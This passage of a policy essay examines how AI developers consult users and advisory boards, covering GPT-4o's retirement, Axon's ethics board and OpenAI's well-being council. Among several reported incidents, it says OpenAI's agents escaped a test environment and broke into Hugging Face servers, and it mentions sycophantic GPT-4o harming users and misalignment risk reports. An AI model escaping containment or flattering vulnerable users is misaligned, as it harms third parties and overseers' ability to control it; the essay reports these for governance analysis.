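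The numbers are small, and all the posts came from 381 accounts, so a few prolific writers could have produced much of the pattern. The two measures are also close in meaning. Complaining that OpenAI "forced" a model on users is almost a claim about rights, so the phrases would tend to occur together whatever caused the protest. Lai treats the statistical result as an association. It does not show that the revolt was "mathematically predictable", although the campaign's press release cites it as evidence of that.

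*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages, written by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted the posts by theme, reason for keeping GPT-4o and demand. About 22,900 posts included a reason. Of these, 37% mentioned trust or a relationship with the model, 31% its style and the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent substitute. A post could count under two reasons.

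Wu's comparison of reasons with demands separates attachment from choice more clearly than the totals do.

| What the post demanded | Posts | Share that cited trust or a relationship | Share that cited users' rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore or keep access to GPT-4o | 11,613 | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| Make OpenAI explain and answer for its decisions | 12,748 | 8.9% | 37.9% |
| Give users more control over which model they use | 5,463 | 10.7% | 50.4% |
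| Provide fair notice and an adequate replacement | 3,203 | 7.4% | 43.9% |

People who wanted the model back cited their relationship with it as often as their rights. Those who demanded an explanation, more control or fair notice cited rights four to six times as often as a relationship. Only 1% of the posts containing a demand included a request for compensation or other redress.

Wu's coding still needs further checking. One person has independently recoded the reasons in a sample of 200 posts, and agreed moderately to well with the majority of five AI models on the main categories. Wu has not yet tested the coding of demands in the same way. Both studies also sample people who cared enough to use a campaign's hashtag, so neither can show how many of ChatGPT's users minded losing GPT-4o.

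Still, the two kinds of loss call for different remedies. A developer can answer much of the complaint about choice by consulting people first, explaining its reasons and giving them time. These steps don't help a person who has lost a companion, unless the developer decides to keep the model. Notice alone did not calm the campaign. Wu found the most posts around the February retirement, which OpenAI had announced in advance, and fewer in August, when it gave no warning. The comparison is rough, because by February the campaign was established and the loss looked final.

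### DeepMind's consultation on AlphaFold

DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts in bioethics and security before releasing predictions from AlphaFold, its system for working out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Hassabis told TIME that the experts thought the benefits of the release far outweighed any risks, and that DeepMind had made some adjustments.

Advice from the outside experts changed which AlphaFold predictions biologists received. DeepMind had considered deleting the low-confidence predictions, but the experts explained why it was important to keep them and how to present the uncertainty, according to DeepMind's account as reposted in *Reflections and lessons on sharing one of our greatest accomplishments* (2023). DeepMind had a definite plan and was still willing to change it, as the first Gunning criterion requires.

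This consultation was easier than one about a chatbot would be, because the experts could examine a fixed set of predictions and biologists broadly agree on what makes such data useful. DeepMind also chose whom to ask and did not have to answer them in public. Google's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life’s molecules* reports that DeepMind consulted more than 50 experts on the next version, but many scientists criticised the publication of AlphaFold 3 without open code. An article from ASBMB, an American society of biochemists, noted that DeepMind had never explicitly given biosecurity as the reason for withholding the code. A published reply to the experts' advice could have settled whether biosecurity was the reason.

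Governments see some models before release, mainly because developers let them. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 by arrangement with Anthropic, and American government testers have also relied on voluntary agreements. In July 2026 Owen Larter, a policy director at Google DeepMind, said the leading developers agreed that models need rigorous testing before release. He hoped a White House executive order process would produce a "durable framework" for it, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). The European Commission has stronger powers under the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents about general-purpose models and test the models itself, but developers do not need its approval to launch.

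### A procedure for consulting before the decision

A developer could turn these lessons into a fixed procedure with seven steps. The periods are only illustrative.

1. Trigger: the developer lists in advance the decisions that require consultation, such as releasing a more powerful class of model, withdrawing a model that people can choose, or noticeably changing a chatbot's behaviour. Its own impression of what is noticeable is not enough, as the April update showed. It could run a blind comparison and consult if most users can tell the old and new versions apart. This can reveal traits for which the developer has no test, and OpenAI had no test for flattery in its launch process.
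2. Briefing: the developer describes the proposal, all its main reasons and the options it has rejected. For the retirement of GPT-4o, the briefing would have included the evidence of harm and the share of paying users who still chose the model.
3. Test access: people use the new version for their ordinary purposes for a week or two and describe it in their own words. The testers should include a random sample of users, a separate sample of heavy users, and specialists such as psychiatrists.
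4. Time limit: consultees get two weeks for a change in behaviour, six weeks for a major release and three months for a withdrawal. When the time is up, the developer may decide even if some of them have not replied.
5. Written response: before the decision takes effect, the developer publishes a summary of the comments and explains which ones it accepted and why it rejected the rest.
6. Emergency exception: if waiting would expose people to serious harm, the developer acts at once and publishes its reasons within days. The measure lapses after 30 days unless the developer has consulted on it by then.
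7. Review afterwards: three months later, the developer compares what happened with what it predicted and asks the same people whether it should change anything.

The delay would be tolerable for a product like ChatGPT. Two-week consultations on each of the five major updates to GPT-4o would have taken ten weeks in its first year, and they could have run alongside the safety tests and A/B tests. A developer might try to avoid triggering a consultation by splitting one big change into several small ones. The blind comparison should therefore be between the new version and the last one on which the developer consulted users, rather than the previous week's version.

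Allowing three months for a withdrawal is consistent with Platformer's argument after the GPT-5 launch that people need at least several months to move to another model, except when there is a risk of catastrophic harm. The developer also has less reason to keep a withdrawal secret than a release, because competitors learn little from knowing that an old model will disappear.

A review after a withdrawal is of little use if the developer has deleted the model. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences it expresses about future models, but not to act on them. API customers get at least 60 days' notice of a retirement. These commitments make it possible to reverse a mistake, but they require Anthropic to consult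 only the model, not its users. Withdrawals can matter a great deal to users. In 2025 Anthropic shut off three Claude 3 models about two months after announcing the change, and some 200 people then attended a mock funeral in San Francisco.

### When users want to keep a harmful model

If OpenAI had consulted users before retiring GPT-4o, it would have heard from people who believed the model had saved their lives. The Journal interviewed a man in Arizona who said it had talked him out of a suicide attempt. In the campaigners' own survey of 604 people, 47% of those who used GPT-4o as an accessibility aid said their therapists viewed this positively. The respondents were volunteers, so the figure is weak evidence about users in general.

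There was also serious evidence of harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. The Human Line Project, a support group, told the Journal that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions it had collected involved GPT-4o. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for 451 days and would appear in many cases through heavy use alone, so the count does not show that it was more dangerous than other models. Direct comparisons are better evidence, and psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

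Consulting users would give a distorted picture of the harm a model has done. People it has helped can say so, but some of those it has harmed are dead or still believe what it told them. A strong wish to keep the model may be a sign of unhealthy dependence, though it would be unfair to assume this of everyone who objects to its withdrawal. Some of the danger also falls on people who don't use the model, and users cannot consent on their behalf. Users should therefore not have a veto when a developer withdraws a model for safety reasons.

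The developer's account should not be decisive either, because the developer may have other motives. Retiring GPT-4o let OpenAI concentrate on the models that most people use, and may have reduced its risk of further lawsuits. Independent clinicians could examine the evidence of harm, and users could explain what they would lose and how much time they would need to switch.

On the published evidence, OpenAI was justified in retiring GPT-4o but not in giving users only 15 days' notice. It had sold access to the model for six months after the August protest, and Altman had said in October that the model was harming some users. If the danger was too urgent to allow longer notice, OpenAI should have acted sooner. It could have closed GPT-4o to new users immediately and given existing users three months, though those who stayed would have faced some further risk.

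Other safety fixes can't wait for a consultation. OpenAI estimated after GPT-5's release that 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a fix improved the chatbot's replies to just 1% of them, delaying it six weeks for consultation would leave 5,600 people with worse replies. But a hasty fix can go wrong, as the September routing did when it rerouted harmless conversations. Under the emergency exception, OpenAI could have begun routing messages about acute distress on the day the system was ready, and consulted users and clinicians before extending it to other emotional topics.

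The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in April 2025 was also too flattering, as Altman acknowledged at the time. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept it to avoid losing recent gains in mathematics, science and coding, and GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default until August. This delay, the longest of 2025, was unrelated to consultation.

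## Consultation about decisions that are kept secret

A user council cannot demand a say in a decision it does not know about. MetLife's works council could go to court because employees had seen their colleagues using the new tools, but chatbot users do not work alongside an AI developer's staff, so they cannot learn of its decisions this way.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping people build biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations with the models between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in a risk report in August 2026, which also disclosed an internal model, called Model 2, that the company has no plans to release. Users could not have asked to be consulted about either before the report, because outsiders did not know about them.

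There are four main ways round this problem. A developer can list in advance the decisions that trigger consultation, keep a register of pending decisions that the council can read, or let the council question staff and see documents. The law can also protect employees who report what the developer has left out.

### Trigger lists and registers

A trigger list names the kinds of decision on which the developer must always consult, so consultation doesn't depend on anyone discovering the decision first. Laws on advanced AI also use triggers, but to require disclosure rather than consultation. The best known is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the act covers developers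 that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report on their risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified model.

The developer can publish that report on launch day, according to METR's (2026) guide to these laws, so the public may learn of a release too late to comment. The risks in question must also threaten to kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example through weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, so the medication restriction would not trigger the laws' requirements.

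A trigger list leaves room for argument about borderline cases. A developer can deny that a modification is "substantial", just as Anthropic can decide that a release does not affect its business enough to require notice to its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for outside evaluators for each new frontier model, except those considered "similarly safe or safer". Somebody has to make that judgment before any outsider has tested the new model. Lists also cover only what their drafters anticipated, and few would have anticipated filters that did not run for contractors.

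A register of the decisions a developer is considering gives the council more initiative, because the council picks which ones to discuss. An entry for the medication change might read "health answers, narrower scope, decision due in May". The council could then ask for a consultation even if the developer thought the change was routine.

SB 53 includes a requirement loosely similar to the register. Every three months, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that these summaries are confidential. They give the state some information about the most secretive kind of decision, but they contain risk assessments rather than plans and may arrive months after the use began.

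Developers might object that a register would leak. They could reduce that risk with codenames, as METR does for the unreleased models it tests. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), each model gets an animal name, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers involved know which developer it belongs to. But even a sparse register reveals something. METR warns its staff not to confirm that they lack access to a model, because people can work out by elimination which models they do have.

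The bigger weakness is that the developer fills in the register and can leave things out. An auditor could later compare the register with the changes users saw, which would expose an omitted product update but probably not an internal use that left no public trace.

### Questioning staff and reading documents

A right to question staff and read documents lets a council check what the developer tells it. No user council has such a right, but outside evaluators have obtained similar access by agreement. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the redacted and unredacted drafts of its report. For a similar review in March 2026, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version.

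Outsiders still need to know what to ask for. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Members of a user council might not have noticed those gaps.

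From 2028, Illinois will give independent auditors a legal right to large AI developers' documents. Developers must hire an auditor every year and hand over everything reasonably necessary for the audit, though they may require the auditor to read documents on their premises and sign a confidentiality agreement. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and the state can request the full version. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audits as the most notable addition to the template Illinois took from California and New York. METR's guide points out that the auditor checks whether the developer followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe.

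California passed two laws on AI auditing in 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813. They create a state-recognised framework that includes independent verification organisations, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the idea behind SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while letting government check their claims, and concludes that California still needs a stronger system for checking them. Auditors can provide part of that system, but an auditor who reviews the files once a year will usually find a skipped consultation long after the decision.

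### Employees who report

Somebody inside the company normally knows when it has skipped a consultation. In the earlier calculation, a suspension deterred the developer only if the chance of discovery was above 37.5%. Suppose 30 employees know that it never put the medication change to the council, and each decides independently whether to report this. A 1.6% chance that any one of them will do so is then enough:

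chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − 0.016)^30 ≈ 38%

If only five people know, each must be about 9% likely to report. The real chance that someone reports is probably lower in both cases, because colleagues who fear the same manager do not decide independently. Still, the calculation shows why protecting employees can matter more than raising fines, and why a developer with something to hide would tell as few employees as possible.

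SB 53 gives special protection to employees in California who assess or manage risk if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities, a supervisor or a colleague with the power to act. Other employees in California have a more general protection if they report a breach of the law. Developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and once they have proved a violation, the company must show that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies.

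Skipping a consultation is usually not illegal, so an employee who reported it might have no protection. A developer could change this by promising consultation in its published framework, because SB 53 makes commitments there legally binding. If the developer promised to consult an outside board before releasing a dangerous model, the Attorney General could seek penalties of up to $1 million for each breach, and employees could safely report a breach to the state. The developer could still withdraw the promise before breaking it.

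SB 53 also does not list user councils or outside evaluators among those to whom employees can safely report. The Illinois law, which takes effect in January 2027, may protect a wider range of disclosures. One of its provisions protects good-faith reports of a violation without naming a recipient, and METR thinks this could cover disclosures to the press or the public.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

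On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its full statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI also said that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It did not say what information was involved.

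The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them outside the company. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that he believes OpenAI punished all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

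The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and it may not be able to describe a leak without making it worse. But if employees don't know which disclosures were forbidden, the cautious ones will say less to evaluators than the rules allow. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to third parties, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed his account and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

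Those contracts could reduce the fear by stating which employees may talk to the assessors and about what. They could also let someone outside management review any dismissal related to such a conversation.

### Who decides what evaluators publish?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies were still seeking strict control over evaluators' publications on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

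Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with decided what to publish. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only the power to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

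The companies' public promises and their contracts can both be genuine, because a developer can let an evaluator state any conclusion and still remove the evidence for it. METR's recent review of Anthropic's August risk report shows how this affects readers. The report had raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". In the review, published on 20 October, METR's best guess was that "low" was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, but it found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers learned that these examples were unfavourable but could not judge how serious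 they were.

METR's next assessment, published on 5 November, relied heavily on confidential evidence. METR spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models roughly twice as fast as before. KSL reports that METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgment more than was ideal.

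Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

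That is a serious argument, but commercial and safety reasons support the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. An evaluator who has seen the full text could give an opinion on this.

Evaluators can at least disclose how much has been redacted. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that, apart from marked exceptions, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A user council could attach a similar statement to its advice.

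Evaluators also have reason to be tactful, since they usually need the developer to invite them back. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face incident, but said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. A council with a legal right of access would have less reason to soften its findings, since it would not need an invitation.

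### When is secrecy justified?

Developers have four main reasons for secrecy, and each justifies hiding different things for a different length of time.

| Reason | What has to stay secret | For how long | What the developer can usually tell users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Training methods and results that reveal them | Perhaps years | What will change for them |
| Security flaws | How to exploit the flaw | Until the developer has fixed it | The full story, after the fix |
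| Market-moving information | Launch dates, prices and major setbacks | Until the announcement | Everything, once it is announced |
| Misuse | How filters work and how to evade them | As long as the filters are in use | Which subjects the filters cover |

Secrecy is most justified for an unfixed security flaw, because disclosing it could cause the harm that consultation is supposed to prevent. Developers also have good reason to delay announcing market-moving information, but a council can receive it earlier if its members agree not to trade on it. METR warns its staff against forecasting on public prediction markets about subjects where they may have inside knowledge.

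Trade secrets are harder to deal with because a reviewer may need them to judge a model's risks. Secrecy also protects mistakes as well as inventions, and a developer can't always tell which it is protecting. Hardly any of the four reasons applies to the medication change. Competitors would learn little from hearing that a chatbot will stop discussing doses, so the developer could consult all its users openly.

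### What can a council do with a secret?

When the developer has a good reason for secrecy, it can brief the council in confidence. Thirty informed members can find errors and suggest alternatives, but users cannot check what the members tell them. EVE Online's players found this when their council had signed a confidentiality agreement.

Members can still vote on a secret decision, and the developer can publish the result without revealing what the vote was about. From a result such as "21 to 9 against", users would at least learn that members seriously disagreed. Outvoted members can record their dissent in a dated statement and leave it with an auditor. If the decision later causes harm, a court or regulator can use the statement to see what the developer knew.

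Delayed publication is more useful to users, provided the agreement sets the date in advance. Otherwise, the developer could keep the advice secret indefinitely. For example, the council's advice on a security flaw could become public 30 days after the fix, and its advice on a launch 90 days after the launch. A developer that wanted a longer delay would have to persuade an independent person to allow it.

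Resignation is a last resort. It attracts attention, but a former member still bound by confidentiality cannot explain what went wrong, and the council loses a critic. Resignations also have less effect as they become more common. Zvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned in October 2026, as saying that such departures had become "something of a cliché".

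A briefing can even leave council members less free to speak than critics who were never briefed. METR's policy is that staff should support comments about AI companies with public information only, and avoid sweeping claims such as that no company is close to a particular ability. Outsiders can speculate publicly about such things. A council's agreement should therefore state that members may always disclose whether the developer consulted them, how long they had, how they voted, and whether the developer refused to show them anything they asked for.

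## How boards have been bypassed or overruled

In June 2022, nine advisers to Axon, the American maker of Taser stun guns and police body cameras, resigned together. They said Axon had announced a new weapon without the consultation it had promised them. Few companies have left such a clear record of a skipped consultation, but a board can become ineffective in other ways. Suppose the charter of the ten-member board in the medication example requires the developer to consult it on every major change to health answers.

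| What the developer does | In the medication example | Bypass? |
|---|---|---|
| Never tells the board | It launches the restriction, and the advisers read about it in the news | Yes |
| Tells the board too late | It informs the advisers on Monday and launches on Tuesday | Yes |
| Asks about a different proposal | It asks about adding a warning to answers on doses, then removes the answers altogether | Yes |
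| Hears the board and overrules it | The advisers oppose the restriction, and the developer launches it anyway | No |
| Dissolves the board | It abolishes the board before the advisers can object | No |

A company bypasses a board when it makes a decision within the board's remit without consulting it in time. The advisers may hear nothing, hear too late or hear about a different plan, so they have no chance to comment on what the company actually does. If the company consults them and then overrules their advice, they have had that chance, which is all an advisory board is entitled to. Dissolving a board differs from bypassing it because it ends the board's role altogether, as when Google abolished its 2019 council before it had met. However, a company may dissolve a board to avoid having to consult it.

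Bypassing a board, ignoring its advice and dissolving it are problems that need different rules. An enforceable duty to consult protects a board from being bypassed, but not from being heard and ignored. Only a guaranteed term protects it from being dissolved. Whether a company has bypassed its board also depends on the board's remit. Meta didn't bypass its Oversight Board when it changed its content rules in January 2025, because the charter gave the Board no right to hear of such changes in advance.

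### Axon and the Taser drones

Axon had worked for about four years with an AI ethics board of academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. The board could only advise, but its chair, the law professor Barry Friedman, said its operating principles required the company to consult it.

This worked fairly well for a time. In 2019 the board concluded that facial recognition was too flawed and biased for body cameras, and Axon left it out of its products. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) lists other results. Axon withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media, supported legislation to control licence plate readers, and set up a separate coalition of community leaders to comment on its products. It also rejected some of the board's advice, which the members accepted as part of an advisory role.

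The board then spent more than a year on Project ION, a plan to put a Taser on a drone. Axon proposed a narrow pilot, in which police would use the drone only where it might keep an officer from having to fire a gun. In the spring of 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against the pilot. Members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also insisted on the controls a responsible pilot would need, and they began work on a public report.

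On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company had begun developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. Axon planned to install the drones in schools and other public places, surround those places with live-streaming cameras, and use AI surveillance to activate the drones. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* reports that the board had never considered mass shootings as a use for the drone. It had, however, warned Axon for years against constant real-time surveillance.

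Axon was entitled to overrule its board and run the narrow pilot. Instead, it announced a different plan from the one it had asked the board about. At least some members learned of the new plan shortly beforehand, in time to object, but that did not amount to consultation. Friedman told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith not to announce it without consulting the board, and the resigning members wrote that they had "pleaded with the company to pull back".

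Smith told the Associated Press that he had gone public partly because he was "catastrophically disappointed" by the police in Uvalde, who had waited more than an hour to confront the gunman, and that he wanted to start a conversation about a possible solution (Balsamo, 2022, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*). On this view, Axon was consulting the whole country instead of a dozen experts. The argument has some force, since parents and teachers had more at stake than the board did. But Axon was already developing the product when it announced it, so it is hard to see the announcement as asking whether to develop it. Friedman also pointed out that the company would have nothing ready for a couple of years, and asked, "What's the emergency?" With that much time, Axon could have spent a few weeks consulting the board with very little harm to its plans.

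On 6 June nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project the same day. The Markup counts 12 board members, which fits the 8–4 vote, while Balsamo says only that a majority left. Smith said it was unfortunate that the members had withdrawn before Axon could hear or address their technical questions. Axon had not submitted the school plan to the board, so members had little opportunity to ask technical questions about it.

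Axon remained interested in armed drones after the resignations stopped the school plan. In September 2022 the company set up an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council to advise on "a limited number of products per year". Axon calls the council independent, but an Axon executive vice president leads it. In 2023 The Markup found that Axon's website had no public reports by the new council and no longer had the old board's reports. In April 2023 Axon wrote that it still saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" weapons, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. A spokesperson said that Axon was still exploring the Taser drone, but was at an early stage and had nothing for sale.

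In January 2023 the former members published a report recommending that armed drones meet standards of accuracy and safety, that police obtain local lawmakers' approval before using them, and that a human make every decision to use force. A foundation that owned Axon shares asked other shareholders to vote to end the programme, and complained that Smith had not committed to following the new council's advice either. Axon opposed the proposal. It estimated that police could have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of the fatal shootings it had examined, but did not share the analysis when The Markup asked about it.

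### Facial recognition comes back

The board's best-known success lasted six years, until 3 December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began the first trial of Axon body cameras with facial recognition. According to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025), up to 50 officers would wear the cameras for the rest of the month. Whenever a camera was recording, the software would compare the faces in view with police mugshots. Officers on patrol would receive no alerts, and specially trained colleagues would check possible matches later. The watch list held about 7,000 people, according to the Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*.

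Smith defended Axon in a statement quoted in Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*, saying that the company had paused its work in 2019 because the technology was not ready, but that the technology was now "significantly more accurate" and the frameworks for oversight were clearer. In a blog post quoted by Sentinel Colorado, he also described the trial as "early-stage field research", not a product launch. Friedman replied that nobody should use a technology with such costs and risks without some clear indication of its benefits.

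Smith's case for reopening the question is reasonable. Advice about a technology's error rate goes out of date, and a company shouldn't have to follow it forever. A trial is also a sensible way to measure accuracy. But this one scanned passers-by who had not agreed to it, and the old board existed to answer questions like whether the software had improved enough to justify scanning them. Axon had since replaced that board with a council led by one of its executives.

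Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, said the police needed her approval before starting the trial, even though it was a pilot. The police replied that the rules required them only to submit a privacy assessment, not to wait for her response. They had submitted it that same week, and McLeod warned that the month-long trial might end before she finished reviewing it.

In Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*, the chair of the city's police commission says the commission looked at the project in September 2025 and did not object because it was only a test. He expected the police to report the results before taking further action.

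### OpenAI's council and the erotic mode

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. The council had eight members (Digital Watch, *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*), from fields such as psychology, psychiatry and the study of how people use computers. In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), OpenAI said the members would advise it and ask questions, but that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make". It had already consulted some of them individually on parental controls. They helped it decide which controls to build first and influenced the tone of the messages telling parents their teenager may be in distress.

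Hours after the announcement, Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would soon allow erotica for verified adults. He had not warned his employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. OpenAI first planned to launch the feature in December, then in the first quarter of 2026. The council therefore began its work after Altman had made a public promise on a subject central to its remit.

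In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on the project, and the members reportedly opposed it unanimously. They argued that erotic conversations could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access them. One member referred to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had told the members that it meant to proceed despite their concerns.

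Whether this counts as bypassing or overruling the council depends on the decision. OpenAI heard the council before it launched the feature, but was ready to overrule its advice on the launch. However, Altman had announced the policy of allowing erotica three months earlier, and by January the policy was no longer at a formative stage. If OpenAI did not ask the council before his post, it bypassed the council on the policy and consulted it only on how to carry the policy out.

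At the start of March, OpenAI postponed the launch to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that the company had put the plan on hold indefinitely. OpenAI told the newspaper that it wanted to study the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments before deciding. When AFP asked for comment, the company said it had "nothing further to add", according to Malay Mail's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot amid rising safety and reputational concerns* (2026).

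The council was one of several sources of pressure. Some employees doubted that an erotic chatbot fitted OpenAI's mission, and a former senior employee told the Financial Times that the issue had contributed to their departure, according to Business Today's *OpenAI shelves erotic chatbot plans indefinitely amid safety fears, investor pushback*. Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with a "relatively small upside". The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive. OpenAI was courting business customers and, Business Today reports, preparing for a possible stock market listing.

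The feature didn't work well either. Engineers found it hard to train models to write explicit material after years of training them to avoid it, and models trained on sexual content also produced scenes of incest and bestiality. OpenAI's age-estimation system at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, it would have misclassified about 12 million of the roughly 100 million weekly users under 18. OpenAI replied that the system met industry standards and that no such system is infallible.

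In January, OpenAI still intended to go ahead despite the council's objection. But the reason it gave in March, the need to study emotional attachments, closely matches the members' warning about dependence. By then the Wall Street Journal had also published that warning, including the phrase "sexy suicide coach", which a company facing lawsuits over users' deaths would not want investors to read.

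The likeliest explanation is that the council made the plan harder to defend, while investors' doubts and technical failures did more to stop it.

It was unclear whether users wanted the plan stopped. In OpenAI's 2025 survey of about 1,000 people, a large share had supported erotica for consenting adults. Because the survey measured what people would like and the council judged what might harm them, a developer that consulted only one would have missed relevant information.

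After the January objection, OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (27 February 2026) that it was working closely with council experts, and announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. In September 2026, the erotic mode still had no launch date and ChatGPT's existing restrictions applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

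### Launches that the overseers heard about afterwards

OpenAI's advisory council learned about the company's erotic mode before it reached users. In two earlier cases, people with more formal authority than the council say that they, or the body concerned, learned of a launch only afterward.

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor at the time, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models before release. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. He added that the board did nothing to prevent a wider release once it found out. Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. It later confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4 and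 that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

The tests clearly bypassed the board, which existed to review such models. Although small, they put an unreleased model in front of members of the public. Microsoft may have thought of them as routine product experiments, and a joint board is easy to overlook when either company can start a test alone.

The second case is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board of directors until November 2023, said in a 2024 podcast that Altman had not told the directors about it in advance. She and other members learned of it on Twitter, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024).

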